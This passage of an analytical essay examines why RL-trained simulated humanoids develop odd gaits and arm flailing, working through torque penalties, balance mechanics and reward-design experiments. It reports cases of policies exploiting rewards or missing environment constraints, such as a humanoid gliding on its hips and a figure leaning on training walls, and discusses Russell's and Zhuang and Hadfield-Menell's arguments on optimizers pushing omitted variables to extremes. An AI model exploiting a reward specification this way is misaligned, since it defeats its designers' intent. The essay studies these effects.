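On the Gymnasium task, such a gap would mainly reflect a difference in speed. Here the reward comes from *DeepMimic* and is higher the more closely the humanoid matches the recording. Since the episodes were about equally long, the higher return under PPO suggests that its humanoids followed the human movement more closely at each step. But the gap could have other causes. The returns come from training, when the policies were still adding randomness to their actions, and an algorithm that adds more will look worse. All three algorithms also used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO best.

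Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *FastTD3* that the gait changed with the algorithm. FastTD3 is a version of TD3 that runs many simulations at once and learns from very large batches of experience. The team trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in MuJoCo Playground, a collection of robot tasks whose rewards researchers had already tuned. The same reward produced a natural walk with PPO, but with FastTD3 it produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unfit for a real robot.

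The team then added stronger penalty terms to the reward, and FastTD3 learned a smoother gait. With the same reward, PPO trained slowly and learned a walk that was too slow to be useful.

| | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | Natural walk | Slow training, and a walk that is too slow |
| Trained with FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements | Smoother, stable walk |

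Each algorithm did well on the reward that people had tuned for it. Seo and colleagues think this is because existing rewards are usually adjusted until PPO gives good results. Designers who work this way add a penalty when they see a fault, so if PPO rarely jerks the arms on a given body, they have no reason to penalize jerky arms strongly. The gap in the reward goes unnoticed until someone switches to another algorithm. If they are right, the natural walk under PPO came partly from the reward and partly from PPO's own tendencies.

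The team illustrated each of the four combinations of algorithm and reward with a single gait and did not measure the arms. Without several seeds for each combination, it's hard to tell how much of the contrast is due to the algorithm rather than chance. Changing the reward helps with this, because stronger penalties altered the gait in the expected direction under both algorithms. The team concluded that episode return, the usual measure, may not capture whether a policy is useful in practice.

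They also applied their recipe to SAC, which, unlike PPO and TD3, rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. The resulting algorithm, FastSAC, trained much faster than ordinary SAC but tended to be unstable. The team suspected that keeping actions random is difficult with so many motors. They discuss FastSAC's training speed and stability, but not whether this randomness makes a humanoid wave its arms more.

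FastTD3 later controlled a real robot, the Booster T1. For that experiment, the team held the robot's arms and waist fixed and controlled 12 joints. The arms could not have flailed, so the robot's success is not evidence that FastTD3 avoids flailing.

### A deliberate search for different gaits

Variety was a by-product in most of these experiments, but it was the aim of *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023). Its method is a type of quality diversity algorithm, which looks for the best policy of each type instead of the best policy overall.

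The researchers sorted gaits by foot contact. For each foot they measured

m = (number of steps with the foot on the ground) / (number of steps in the episode).

For each foot, m is the fraction of time it touches the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The two values place a gait on a square grid, with the left foot along one side and the right foot along the other. Each cell keeps the highest-scoring policy found so far with those contact times. In one of the fast gaits, the humanoid jumped along with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 22%.

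The search uses PPO to work out which changes to the current policy would raise its reward, the contact time of its left foot or that of its right foot. It mixes these changes in random proportions to make new policies, tests them, and places each in its cell of the grid if it beats the policy already there. It then trains the current policy towards the part of the grid with the most room for improvement, which is often empty.

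Batra and colleagues ran their search on a version of the humanoid task in Brax, a simulator built to run many copies of a body at once. The humanoid had 17 motors, and the reward combined forward progress, stability and low energy use. For comparison, they also ran the search without the foot-contact measures, and ran ordinary PPO while saving policies during training. The grid for this comparison had 100 cells.

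| Method | Share of cells filled | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 98.67% | 9,677 |
| Search without foot-contact measures | 32.06% | 9,653 |
| Ordinary PPO, policies saved during training | Under 1% | 9,651 |

The search for variety and ordinary PPO reached almost identical best rewards, so looking for variety did not make the search's best gait worse. Ordinary PPO filled practically none of the grid. A single PPO run is therefore a poor guide to the gaits possible on this body, even when its score is as good as any.

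However, a filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a good gait. The total score over all the cells in the full search was about 359,000, or roughly 3,600 points per filled cell, which is well under half the score of the best runner. So the reward did distinguish between many of these gaits, and most ways of using the feet scored much worse than the best. Some of the weaker policies might have improved with more training, but others face a physical limit, since a humanoid that always keeps both feet on the ground has to shuffle.

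Foot contact is also a coarse way to describe movement. It records how long each foot is down but not when, so a two-footed jump and an alternating run can fall in the same cell. It ignores the arms. If two humanoids had the same footwork and one waved its arms, the grid would keep only the one with the higher score. The results therefore show variety in leg movement, but not how many different arm movements would earn a similar reward.

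### Walking without feet

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes what happened when Batra and colleagues removed the termination height. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air as though it were gliding over the ground. Both feet had contact times near zero, which put the gait in a corner of the grid that looks impossible for a walker.

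The termination height normally prevents this by ending the episode. The rule also has a practical purpose that has little to do with posture. The training program scores early steps partly by the rewards that follow them, so if a humanoid walks well for ten seconds, falls, and then thrashes on the ground until time runs out, the penalties for thrashing count against the good walking. Ending the episode at the fall removes that noise and saves computing time, but it also removes any chance of discovering that a fallen body can move forward.

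This gait would have ended the episode at once in the standard task, so it is weak evidence about that task. But it does show that some of the apparent preference for upright walking comes from the termination rule, not the reward for speed. Dharna and colleagues compare it with an earlier search that used a similar method on a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved without its feet touching the ground. They don't report a reward for the hip-driven humanoid, so we don't know how its speed compares with an upright runner's. It could be slow, because a method that searches for unusual foot contact will keep a slow gait if no other gait fills the same cell.

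DeepMind's Control Suite doesn't use termination and instead makes height part of the reward. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, an adaptation of those tasks for another simulator, sets the standing height at 1.4, the walking speed at 1 and the running speed at 10. A humanoid in a low posture can continue but earns less reward. Many styles of movement are still possible, as Tassa and colleagues acknowledged.

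### From a range of gaits to a cause

If a gait earns a high return, the reward allows it. Evolution strategies produced sideways walking, and a single such run is enough to show that the humanoid can succeed without facing forward. The absence of a gait is much weaker evidence, since TRPO never produced sideways walking even though the reward allows it. The number of high-return gaits found so far is therefore a minimum for the number the reward allows, and further runs can raise that minimum but not lower it.

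How often a gait appears depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward. Random search went from standing still to walking when Mania and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward at each step. Seo and colleagues got different arm behavior from the same reward by changing the algorithm. A figure such as "a quarter of humanoids walk oddly" would therefore apply only to one algorithm with particular settings.

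The hundred runs of random search all began with every weight at zero, so differences in the starting policy can't explain why one humanoid hopped and another walked backward. The differences must have come from the random changes tried in each run and from small variations in the humanoid's starting pose and speed. This still doesn't show when during a run the gait settled into hopping, or why it did so then.

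Finding out what makes a run settle on one gait would take a different experiment. Researchers could save a policy at many points in its training, restart from each point several times with fresh random numbers, and see when the restarted runs begin to end in the same gait. If nearly all the runs restarted after the tenth update hopped, but few of those restarted after the fifth did, the cause would lie between those updates. Researchers could then compare the rewards of the policies tried in that interval.

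Most of these descriptions are about legs and direction of travel, not arms. Recht did not say which part of the champion's gait was goofy. The humanoid on its hips held its hands in the air, but it had also lost the use of its feet. Only Seo and colleagues single out the arms of a robot that walked, and they removed the abrupt movements by strengthening the penalties.

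## Why the reward leaves the arms almost free

The abrupt arm movements in the FastTD3 experiments faded when Seo and colleagues strengthened the penalties. But DeepMind's reward and the Gymnasium reward already penalized motor commands, including those to the arms. The arms' share of that penalty is small and easy to calculate.

### The price of arm effort

The penalty is a fixed weight times the sum of the squared commands, so how much the arms can add to it depends on the number of arm motors and the largest command each accepts. Gymnasium lists both for its humanoid. Heess and colleagues say that their humanoid has 21 motors in its whole body, but they don't give the range of the commands. DeepMind's *humanoid.xml* (2021), a later model of the figure, also has 21 motors, six of which drive the arms, and every command lies between −1 and 1. The 2017 body may have differed in detail.

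| | DeepMind | Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Motors in the arms | 6 of 21 | 6 of 17 |
| Largest command | 1 | 0.4 |
| Weight on squared commands | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| All arm motors at full effort | 0.12 points per step | 0.096 points per step |
| The same cost as lost forward speed | about 0.12 m/s | about 0.08 m/s |
| All arm motors at half effort | 0.03 points per step | 0.024 points per step |

Running at DeepMind's speed cap of 4 m/s earns 3.94 points per step before the torque penalty. Pushing every arm motor to its limit at every step subtracts about 3% of that. Waving draws a smaller penalty, because an arm that swings back and forth needs full effort only briefly, if at all. On the Gymnasium task, full effort in the arms for a whole episode subtracts 96 points, and the best humanoid that Mania and colleagues trained scored 11,600.

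Heess and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on torques, but u almost certainly means the motor commands. In the released model, a full command to a shoulder motor produces 20 newton-metres of torque. If u were measured in newton-metres, the penalty for one shoulder motor at full effort would be 0.02 × 20² = 8 points per step, twice what the humanoid can earn by running. The main hip motor, at 120 newton-metres, would lose it 288 points per step. No humanoid could have learned to run under penalties that large.

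A full command incurs the same penalty at any joint but produces six times as much torque at the main hip motor as at a shoulder. Because the penalty squares the command, a given torque is penalised 36 times as heavily at the shoulder as at that hip motor. Moving the arms still incurs little penalty because they are light and need little torque.

### Effort and movement

Because the reward penalizes arm effort, a humanoid with the highest possible return would not waste any. If two policies run at the same speed, fall equally often and use their legs in the same way, but one also sends the arms commands that change nothing else, that policy receives a larger penalty and a lower return. So if a trained humanoid keeps spending effort on its arms, either the effort helps it or training has not yet removed the waste.

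This argument covers only effort, and an arm can move without it. The torso shakes a limp arm at every stride, even when the arm receives no commands. In DeepMind's model the shoulders and elbows offer little resistance to this shaking, because their damping is 0.2, compared with 5 at the hips, and the shoulder springs are weak too. Holding such an arm still on a bouncing torso takes effort, so a loose arm can earn more reward than a still one. This may explain some of the flailing in the videos.

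A reward can penalize more than the commands. *Eureka* (2023), a study in which a language model wrote reward functions, includes a humanoid reward with separate penalties for energy use and for joints at their limits. The joint-limit penalty matters for posture because a limb resting against a joint limit is supported without motor effort.

### How arms can steady a runner

When a runner's right leg swings forward and the left leg swings back, the legs carry angular momentum about the vertical axis, and the trunk tends to turn the other way. The feet can resist this turn by pushing against the ground, but while both are in the air, nothing outside the body can resist it.

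The dimensions in DeepMind's model allow a rough estimate. If the limbs have the density of water, a leg weighs about 8.6 kg and an arm about 2.9 kg. The hips are 0.1 metres from the midline and the shoulders 0.17 metres. A limb's contribution to the twist is roughly its mass times its distance from the midline times its forward speed relative to the trunk. If the centre of mass of one leg moves forward at 1 m/s and that of the other moves back at the same speed, the legs together contribute

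2 × 8.6 × 0.1 × 1 ≈ 1.7 kg·m²/s.

Arms that swing the opposite way at speed w contribute 2 × 2.9 × 0.17 × w, or about 1.0 × w. They cancel the legs' contribution when w is about 1.7 m/s. At one and a half strides per second, straight arms would have to swing about 36 degrees forward and 36 degrees back, which is brisk but ordinary.

The motors would need around 16 newton-metres at the peak of each swing, which lowers the reward by about 0.01 points per step for both arms. The penalty over a 1,000-step episode is 12 points, as much as the humanoid earns in three steps of running. A fall with 300 steps left loses nearly 1,200 points, so the swing would make up for its penalty if it prevented one such fall in a hundred episodes. Even full effort in every arm motor, with a penalty of 120 points per episode, would do so if it prevented one such fall in ten episodes.

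The arms can also do this job without swinging. A body resists turning more when its mass is further from the axis, and the effect grows with the square of the distance. The resistance of DeepMind's figure to turning (its moment of inertia) is about 0.5 kg·m² with the arms hanging down and about 1.8 kg·m² with them stretched out sideways. If the ground didn't resist the turn, the leg swing in the example would rotate the body about 21 degrees each way with the arms down and about 6 degrees with them out. Holding the arms out takes about 8 newton-metres per shoulder, which lowers the reward by less than 0.01 points per step in total.

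So a posture that looks absurd on a runner could stabilise the body with little effort. It may also be easier to discover than a proper arm swing, because it doesn't have to match the timing of the legs. Hands held straight overhead need another explanation, because they are close to the vertical axis, where they would do little against this twist, and they raise the body's centre of mass.

In *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jeon and Kim (2025) measured such effects on a 25-kilogram humanoid robot and a simulation of it. The arms make up nearly 23% of the robot's mass, against about 14% for DeepMind's humanoid by the estimate above, so their motion affects the body more. The team trained separate policies for the legs and arms. They rewarded the leg policy for following a commanded velocity and a stepping rhythm,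 and the arm policy for keeping the body's angular momentum about the vertical axis close to a target and damping sideways and forward tipping. The robot learned to swing its arms against its legs, so that their contributions to angular momentum largely cancelled. The arms also reacted to pushes that twisted the body.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained one version with fixed arms and another with moving arms but no reward for controlling momentum. Over ten walking steps, the version with the momentum reward had the smallest peak in the twisting moment between foot and ground. The version with moving arms but no momentum reward had higher peaks and a wider spread, which the team takes as a sign that uncontrolled arm motion can make walking less stable.

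Their result shows that arm motion can help, but that arms that are free to move don't necessarily help. It is limited evidence about DeepMind's humanoid because the rewards differed. Without the momentum terms, the reward for the robot's arm policy only regularised arm movement, so the policy earned nothing extra when the legs walked better. DeepMind's humanoid had one reward for the whole body, and any arm movement that prevented a fall would have raised it. The robot with unrewarded arms shows that arms can move without serving a function, but it doesn't show that training would have failed to find useful arm movements if they had been rewarded.

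### Why useless effort can survive training

Training removes a wasteful habit only if its effect on returns is detectable. Suppose that quieter arms would raise the reward by 0.03 points per step, or 30 points in a 1,000-step episode, and that stumbles and falls make returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 900 points. Both numbers are invented, but neither is extreme for a humanoid that still falls occasionally. A researcher would need about 7,200 episodes each of a quiet-armed and a busy-armed policy to separate their average returns by two standard errors. In an algorithm comparison on flat ground, Heess and colleagues trained the humanoid with batches of 128,000 steps, enough for 128 episodes of that length.

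PPO needs less data than this comparison suggests. The penalty for an arm command arrives in the same step as the command, and the learned estimate of future reward removes some of the noise from the rest of the reward. The pressure towards quieter arms also acts in the same direction in every batch, so its effect accumulates over many updates. A weak signal should make progress slow, but vigorous and completely useless effort would remain unchanged only if training were very short or some opposing pressure sustained it.

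The incentive to reduce arm effort weakens as the effort falls. The penalty for a single command u is 0.02u², so its slope is 0.04u, which is 0.04 at full effort and 0.004 at a tenth of full effort. Training should therefore remove violent effort long before it removes small twitches.

Two features of DeepMind's training may have further slowed the policy in learning to reduce its arm movements. The program rescaled the advantages in each batch by their spread, so the arm penalty's influence depended on its share of the total variation. Balance and speed probably accounted for most of that variation. PPO also limited each update to the policy as a whole, so large changes to the legs would have left little room for changes to the arms.

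Exploration also adds random movement. In the comparison runs, the policy network set both the average command for each motor and the amount of randomness around it. Random commands to the hips can make the humanoid fall, so training strongly favors reducing them, but random commands to the arms mostly lower the reward by a fraction of a point. A humanoid could finish training with steady legs and noisy arms, and a video that includes the randomness would show the arms twitching. Running the same policy with only its average commands would show how much of the twitching comes from the randomness.

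Redundancy means that a very large number of postures earn almost the same reward. If each of the six arm joints could hold five positions, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 arm postures. The motor effort needed to hold most of them would lower the reward by a few hundredths of a point or less, and the legs could probably adapt to many of them.

After the legs have adapted to one of these postures, changing it becomes harder. A toy score shows why:

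score = −(a − l)² − 0.01a².

Here a is the height of the arms and l is the height for which the leg movement has been tuned. The best solution has both at 0. Suppose the humanoid has settled with both at 1, for a score of −0.0100. If it lowers its arms to 0.9 and the legs do not adjust, the score drops to −0.0181. If both move to 0.9, the score improves to −0.0081, but random exploration rarely tries the matching changes together. Lowering the arms alone very slightly, to 0.99, improves the score by about 0.0001.

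The humanoid in this toy example is on a narrow ridge that rises very gently towards the best solution, not in a local optimum. Training could move slowly along the ridge if the noise were low enough. A real humanoid could be in a local optimum if holding its arms lower required a quite different stride.

### Russell's claim about extreme values

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made a well-known AI safety argument about variables that an objective leaves out. When a system optimizes a function of many variables but the objective depends on only some of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He was commenting in an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's (2014) essay *The Myth Of AI*. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description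 of AI risk* shows that he was writing about highly capable AI and the difficulty of writing down human values, not about gaits.

The reward has no term for arm position, but that alone does not explain why the arms sometimes end up in extreme positions. If a variable has no effect on the objective, optimization does not push it in any direction, so it may drift or stay where it started. Extreme values become likely when the variable affects something the objective does include, and more of it keeps helping. This could explain arms held out to the side, though not arms that merely wander. If resistance to twisting is useful, each extra centimetre of reach adds resistance with little downside, so the best position could be as far out as the joints allow.

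*dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions Russell's claim on related grounds. It says the claim is "not immediately obvious" and is likely to hold when the system drives some variable to a value that would not normally occur. If the target is an ordinary value, the pressure on everything else may be lower. The post then gives a reason why an ordinary target can still cause trouble. A system that earns −(v − 15)² for some quantity v has an expected score of

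−variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)².

It gains by getting the average right and also by reducing the variation, and very low variation is itself unusual.

DeepMind's humanoid had a target of this kind, because speed above 4 m/s earned no extra reward. If its speed alternates between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s as it strides, it averages 4 m/s, but the slow moments lose half a point and the fast moments don't make up for it. It therefore earns about 0.25 points per step less than it would at a steady 4 m/s, which is twice the penalty for full effort in every arm motor. If arm movement smoothed out the stride, training would favor a lot of it. The humanoid could also avoid most of the loss by averaging 4.5 m/s, if its legs could run that fast.

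### A formal version and its conditions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of the worry about omitted variables. The state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person prefers more of each. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so increasing one eventually requires decreasing another. The person gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot optimizes it completely.

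Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

This alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The robot's complete optimization then brings the person's utility below any level one cares to name. One set of sufficient conditions involves the sensitivity of each attribute,

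(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is the person's utility, C measures use of the shared resources and sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. This is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on the attribute. It has to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. U and C must also be sums of separate terms for each attribute, and every attribute must keep using some minimum amount of resources as it increases.

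Their example is a recommender system that optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community well-being, which compete for the same limited attention. Overall utility rises at first, then falls as the system diverts more attention from diversity and well-being.

If speed and low effort are taken to be in the humanoid's objective and ordinary-looking arms are not, it is doubtful that the first theorem applies. It requires that slightly less natural arm movement always increases speed or saves effort. But the motors do not share a supply of power. Each has its own limit, so keeping the arms quiet leaves the legs just as strong. The torque penalty does add up effort across the body, but it favours quiet arms. Only the mechanics of balance could create the required trade-off, and ordinary arm swing may be one of the best solutions there. If so, looks and reward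 would improve together.

The model also assumes complete optimization. Humanoid training stops far short of that, as the slow and low-scoring seeds in DeepMind's study and in the random search runs showed. The arms can't look arbitrarily strange either, because the shoulder joints in DeepMind's humanoid have a range of 145 degrees. A humanoid with its arms at that limit still gets across the hurdles.

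The theorem's prediction is also hard to reconcile with the good-looking humanoids that DeepMind obtained for every terrain. If earning more reward required looking worse, the best-trained humanoids should all have had dreadful arm movements. So the theorem does not explain the arms well unless they are tightly coupled to balance. It may better explain hard landings, for example, because DeepMind's reward did not penalize impact and a runner may well gain speed by hitting the ground harder.

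One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to require the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitably written objective can then no longer rise while the person's utility falls. Locking the humanoid's arms is a crude version of this. Another remedy is to update the objective as the person sees what the robot does, much as designers add penalty terms after watching a gait.

### What the simulated body leaves out

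Some of the odd movement may come from the simulated body rather than the reward. Dharna and colleagues separate cases where a program exploits a badly written objective from cases where the objective is fine but the environment lacks a constraint that people take for granted. They put the humanoid that slid along on its hips in the second group. A human body gives a person running with both arms in the air reasons to lower them, and no reward designer would think to write those reasons down.

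The simulated humanoid does not tire. Its motors are as strong on the last step as on the first, and holding its arms out incurs the same torque penalty at every step. A person would eventually find the effort unpleasant, but Gymnasium episodes last at most 15 seconds, and most people can hold their arms out for that long. Fatigue would matter more in longer episodes, or if it carried over from one episode to the next.

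**Pain and injury.** The humanoid feels no pain and suffers no injury when it hits its own torso, forces a joint against its limit or lands on a straight knee. A penalty for these could greatly change how the legs move. It would affect the arms mainly when they hit the body or rest at a joint limit.

In DeepMind's model, a motor acts directly on each joint. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists muscle and tendon elements, but the model uses neither. The Gymnasium humanoid has two tendons, both between hip and knee. A simulated motor can switch from full force in one direction to full force in the other between two commands. A muscle needs time to build up force and to relax, which filters out rapid reversals. Leaving out this delay could account for much of the jerkiness in irregular flailing, but it explains less about arms that stay up.

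**Air resistance.** The model file sets no air density, so the arms move without drag. Drag would make little difference at the speeds in these videos. A forearm of the model's size moving at 6 m/s would meet about half a newton of drag, which would add around 0.2 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, or 1% of what one shoulder motor can produce.

The torque penalty is also a poor estimate of the energy a living body uses. Measurements on people give a better idea of how much energy arm swing uses and saves.

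### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results if someone changes the arms or their price.

| Test | If the effort helps | If the effort is left over | If the arms hang loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch with the arms locked | Slower running or more falls | Same return or slightly higher | Depends on whether the loose swing was useful |
| Raise the cost of arm commands late in training | Effort persists, or speed and balance suffer as it shrinks | Effort fades with no loss of speed | No change, since there is no effort to remove |
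| Switch off the arm motors in a trained humanoid | More falls | Little change, unless the legs rely on the arm posture | No change |

Retraining is the most important of these because it lets the legs adapt. The locked arms should keep their mass, and the researchers should try several positions, since arms locked out to the side would still resist twisting. Removing the arms altogether is a different test because it also makes the body lighter. LocoMuJoCo's *Source code for loco_mujoco.environments.humanoids.base_humanoid* has one setting that removes all the arm joints and their motors and another that replaces the motors with muscles, so a researcher could test two of the explanations on one body. Either comparison needs many seeds, because quiet arms are expected to raise the return by at most a few per cent, and gaits from different seeds can differ in return by far more.

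An advantage of raising the penalty late in training is that the humanoid can already run. If the weight on the arm motors alone went up tenfold, the penalty for using them at full effort in DeepMind's humanoid would rise from 0.12 to 1.2 points per step, which should be large enough to affect what it learns. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Humanoid*, a variant of the Gymnasium task, reports forward speed and control cost separately, which makes it easier to see whether they fall together. Its control cost combines all 17 motors, so the researchers would have to record the arm commands separately.

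Finding the right penalty weight could be difficult. *Learning to Get Up* (2022), a study of simulated humanoids that rise from the floor, tried penalizing fast joint movement to make them get up slowly. The penalty had almost no effect at a low weight and made training unstable at a higher one. Increasing the weight gradually, and only for the arms, would reduce that risk.

The results could well be mixed. For example, a trained humanoid might fall as soon as its arm motors lose power, while humanoids that learn with locked arms run just as fast. That would mean the first humanoid's gait depends on the arm effort, even though running doesn't require it.

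## Experiments that changed the reward, the body or the examples

Several groups have changed one part of a simulated walker's training and studied the resulting gait. They rarely changed anything about the arms alone, so most of their results concern legs and posture, though a few are directly about arm movement.

### Cheaper effort and a clearer stride

In *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, Jackson and Channon reduced the penalty for effort and got a clearer stepping gait. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trained humanoids moved oddly because the penalty was too small.

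The researchers trained humanoids in Humanoid-v1, an early version of the Gymnasium task, using a copy of OpenAI's evolution strategy. Each condition had 20 runs of 600 updates. Under the default reward, many humanoids shuffled, sliding along the floor with small foot movements.

Jackson and Channon then multiplied the control cost by 0.25, a value they picked after early tests of multipliers between 0.2 and 5. They applied the reduction throughout each episode in one version, from step 150 in another, and from step 500, halfway through a full episode, in a third. They tried delaying it because their walkers needed a "catch" phase to get from the starting pose into a repeating stride, and they thought that a lower penalty on effort might disrupt this phase.

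With the discount applied from step 500, median speed and median distance both more than doubled. The two groups still overlapped considerably: based on the reported rank statistic, a random run with the discount would be faster than a random default run about 72% of the time. Jackson and Channon report significant gains only for this version, so the delay may matter, or this version may have done best of the three by chance.

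The researchers illustrate each condition with one high-performing gait. The default humanoid shuffled from the knees, and neither leg passed the other. The humanoid with the discount also shuffled, but it put each leg in front in turn. The researchers did not count how many of the 20 runs in each group produced the gait shown.

If the weights matched the current defaults, the reduction in the effort penalty added at most 0.2 points per timestep, as much as the humanoid would gain by moving 0.16 m/s faster. The speed reward already favoured a much faster gait, so the reduction is very unlikely to have changed which gait scored best. It more likely changed which gaits training could find, because a longer stride takes more effort immediately but increases the reward only once the humanoid can keep its balance while taking it.

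The control cost also penalizes effort per time step. Someone who shuffles uses little effort each second but may use more per metre than someone who strides, because shuffling covers little ground. Jackson and Channon suggest that their discount helped by making effort per time step less important once the humanoid had developed a rhythm.

### A stricter rule about balance

Separately, Jackson and Channon left the control cost alone and changed the termination condition. An episode ended if the torso's centre of mass moved outside a circle on the ground centred midway between the feet. The circle's radius was a fixed fraction of the distance from that midpoint to either foot. With the feet 60 cm apart and a fraction of 0.75, the torso's centre of mass had to stay within 22.5 cm of the midpoint horizontally.

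Fractions of 0.75 and 0.5 both more than doubled median speed and distance. At 0.25 the rule was too strict, and no successful gait emerged. But the high-performing gait shown for 0.75 is stranger than the default shuffle. The humanoid drags itself forward on one leg while pumping one arm for momentum, a gait the researchers had never seen under the default rule.

The full control penalty applied to this humanoid, including its arms. If the pumping did add momentum, the reward it gained outweighed the penalty, and a moderately larger penalty would not necessarily have stopped it. Jackson and Channon didn't switch off the arm to test this. The rule contains nothing about arms, and it also rewards a wide stance, since moving the feet apart enlarges the circle.

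With the discount and the 0.75 rule combined, the humanoids were about as fast as with either change alone. The best gaits were wide-legged shuffles, in which the legs never crossed, or one-legged drags. The clearer stride disappeared, even though effort was still penalized less in the second half of each episode.

The combination did help when Jackson and Channon added random noise to the trained humanoids' motor commands. At a noise level of 0.4, as large as the biggest command the current task accepts, the median humanoid trained with both changes travelled more than twice as far as the median in any other group. Either change alone was no better than the default at this level. Three of the four illustrated gaits became looser or more erratic under noise, with more flailing of the limbs. The arm-pumping humanoid kept pumping and only arched its back a little more. The policies were the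 same in the clean and noisy tests, so the noise caused the extra flailing.

### A high price for effort, with help at the start

Yu and colleagues wanted their simulated bodies to move symmetrically and with little effort. When they penalized effort heavily enough, ordinary PPO failed, and the bodies learned to stand still or fall over slowly.

To get past this stage, the researchers added simulated assistance at the pelvis. It acted like a spring, keeping the body from falling sideways and pushing it towards the target speed. The learner could then work on balancing forwards and backwards while saving effort. The program weakened the assistance as the learner improved and removed it for the last stage of training.

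The form of the help affected what the figure learned. In an earlier attempt, Yu and colleagues put a wall on each side of the figure and gradually moved the walls apart. The figure learned to lean on a wall, and it leaned further as the gap widened, until it fell.

For symmetry, they used the idea that a body in a mirrored pose should make the mirrored movement. They added this term to the quantity that training minimises:

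L = Σ ‖π(s) − Ψₐ(π(Ψₒ(s)))‖².

Here π(s) is the average command in state s, Ψₒ swaps left and right in the state, and Ψₐ swaps them back in the command. The program computes the policy's command for the mirrored state, mirrors that command, and penalises any difference from the command for the original state. It can do this at every time step, whereas measuring the finished gait requires at least one full stride.

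The table compares training with assistance alone to training with both assistance and the mirror term. The biped is a lower body without arms.

| | Average torque, assistance alone | Average torque, with mirror term | Asymmetry, assistance alone | Asymmetry, with mirror term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, walking | 2.98 | 2.01 | 0.113 | 0.015 |
| Biped, running | 6.05 | 5.57 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid, walking | 7.84 | 6.20 | 0.069 | 0.008 |
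| Humanoid, running | 18.56 | 17.10 | 0.039 | 0.014 |

The mirror term reduced torque as well as asymmetry, although it doesn't penalise torque. It stops the two legs from learning separate control rules, but it doesn't strictly forbid a limp, since a policy could limp on the left in one pose and on the right in the mirrored pose.

Yu and colleagues also trained the biped to walk with ordinary PPO and a quarter of the usual effort penalty. It stayed upright, but its movement was jerky and it used about three times as much torque as it did with their own method. Jackson and Channon had cut the penalty by the same factor and got a better stride. One difference is that the biped had a target speed of 1 m/s, so extra effort could gain it little reward, while Jackson and Channon's humanoid could gain more by going faster. Their humanoid was also subject to the full penalty for the first half of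 every episode. The jerky biped had an asymmetry of only 0.042, lower than with assistance alone, so a symmetric gait can still look bad.

The humanoid's arms behaved much like a person's. They mostly hung relaxed with little swing during walking, but during running the humanoid actively swung them against the angular momentum of its legs, which steadied the torso. The reward had no term for arm position and the training used no recorded movement, so a reward with few terms can produce ordinary-looking arm movement. The evidence for what caused the change between walking and running is weaker, because Yu and colleagues judged the arm movement from the results and did not test a runner whose arms could not move. They also halved the effort penalty for running, so its effect cannot be separated from that of speed.

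The body itself also affected the style. When they greatly increased the strength of the humanoid's legs in preliminary trials, it hopped.

*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler way to enforce symmetry. The paper collects entries to a 2017 contest for controlling a muscle-driven model on an obstacle course. One team mirrored every recorded step and trained on both copies. Without the mirrored copies, the model could learn to use the muscles of only one leg while the other leg followed. In the team's larger set of runs, the best score was 38.46 with mirroring and 30.90 without it. The limping gait scored lower, so it is better explained by training that failed to find a better gait than by a reward that favours limping.

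### Reward at every step or only at the end

Locomotion rewards are usually dense, but *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (Harnack, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when most of that feedback is removed. The researchers trained a "compass walker", which has two straight legs joined at the hip and no knees, torso or arms.

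In the sparse version, the walker received its main reward at the end of a 10-second episode, in proportion to the distance covered. It also lost 10 points for falling and a little for abrupt changes in torque. A second version added 0.01 points for each step on which the hip moved forward, at any speed, and subtracted 0.01 for each step on which it did not.

A third version rewarded the order of movements in a stride. Each leg's angle and angular velocity can be positive or negative, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Stable walking needs only four of them, in a fixed order. The swing leg starts behind the body and comes forward past the vertical, then the supporting leg passes the vertical, and finally the swing leg moves back slightly before it lands. The walker gained 0.01 points for staying in this cycle and lost 0.01 for leaving it. A fourth version combined the forward and cycle rewards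 at half weight each.

Harnack and colleagues ran each version with 15 seeds. Training with the forward or cycle reward neared its best level after about 200,000 steps, while training with the sparse reward took longer and reached markedly shorter distances. The combined version covered the greatest distance. The cycle reward alone gave the most consistent distances, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 1.19 for the forward reward and 1.30 for the sparse one.

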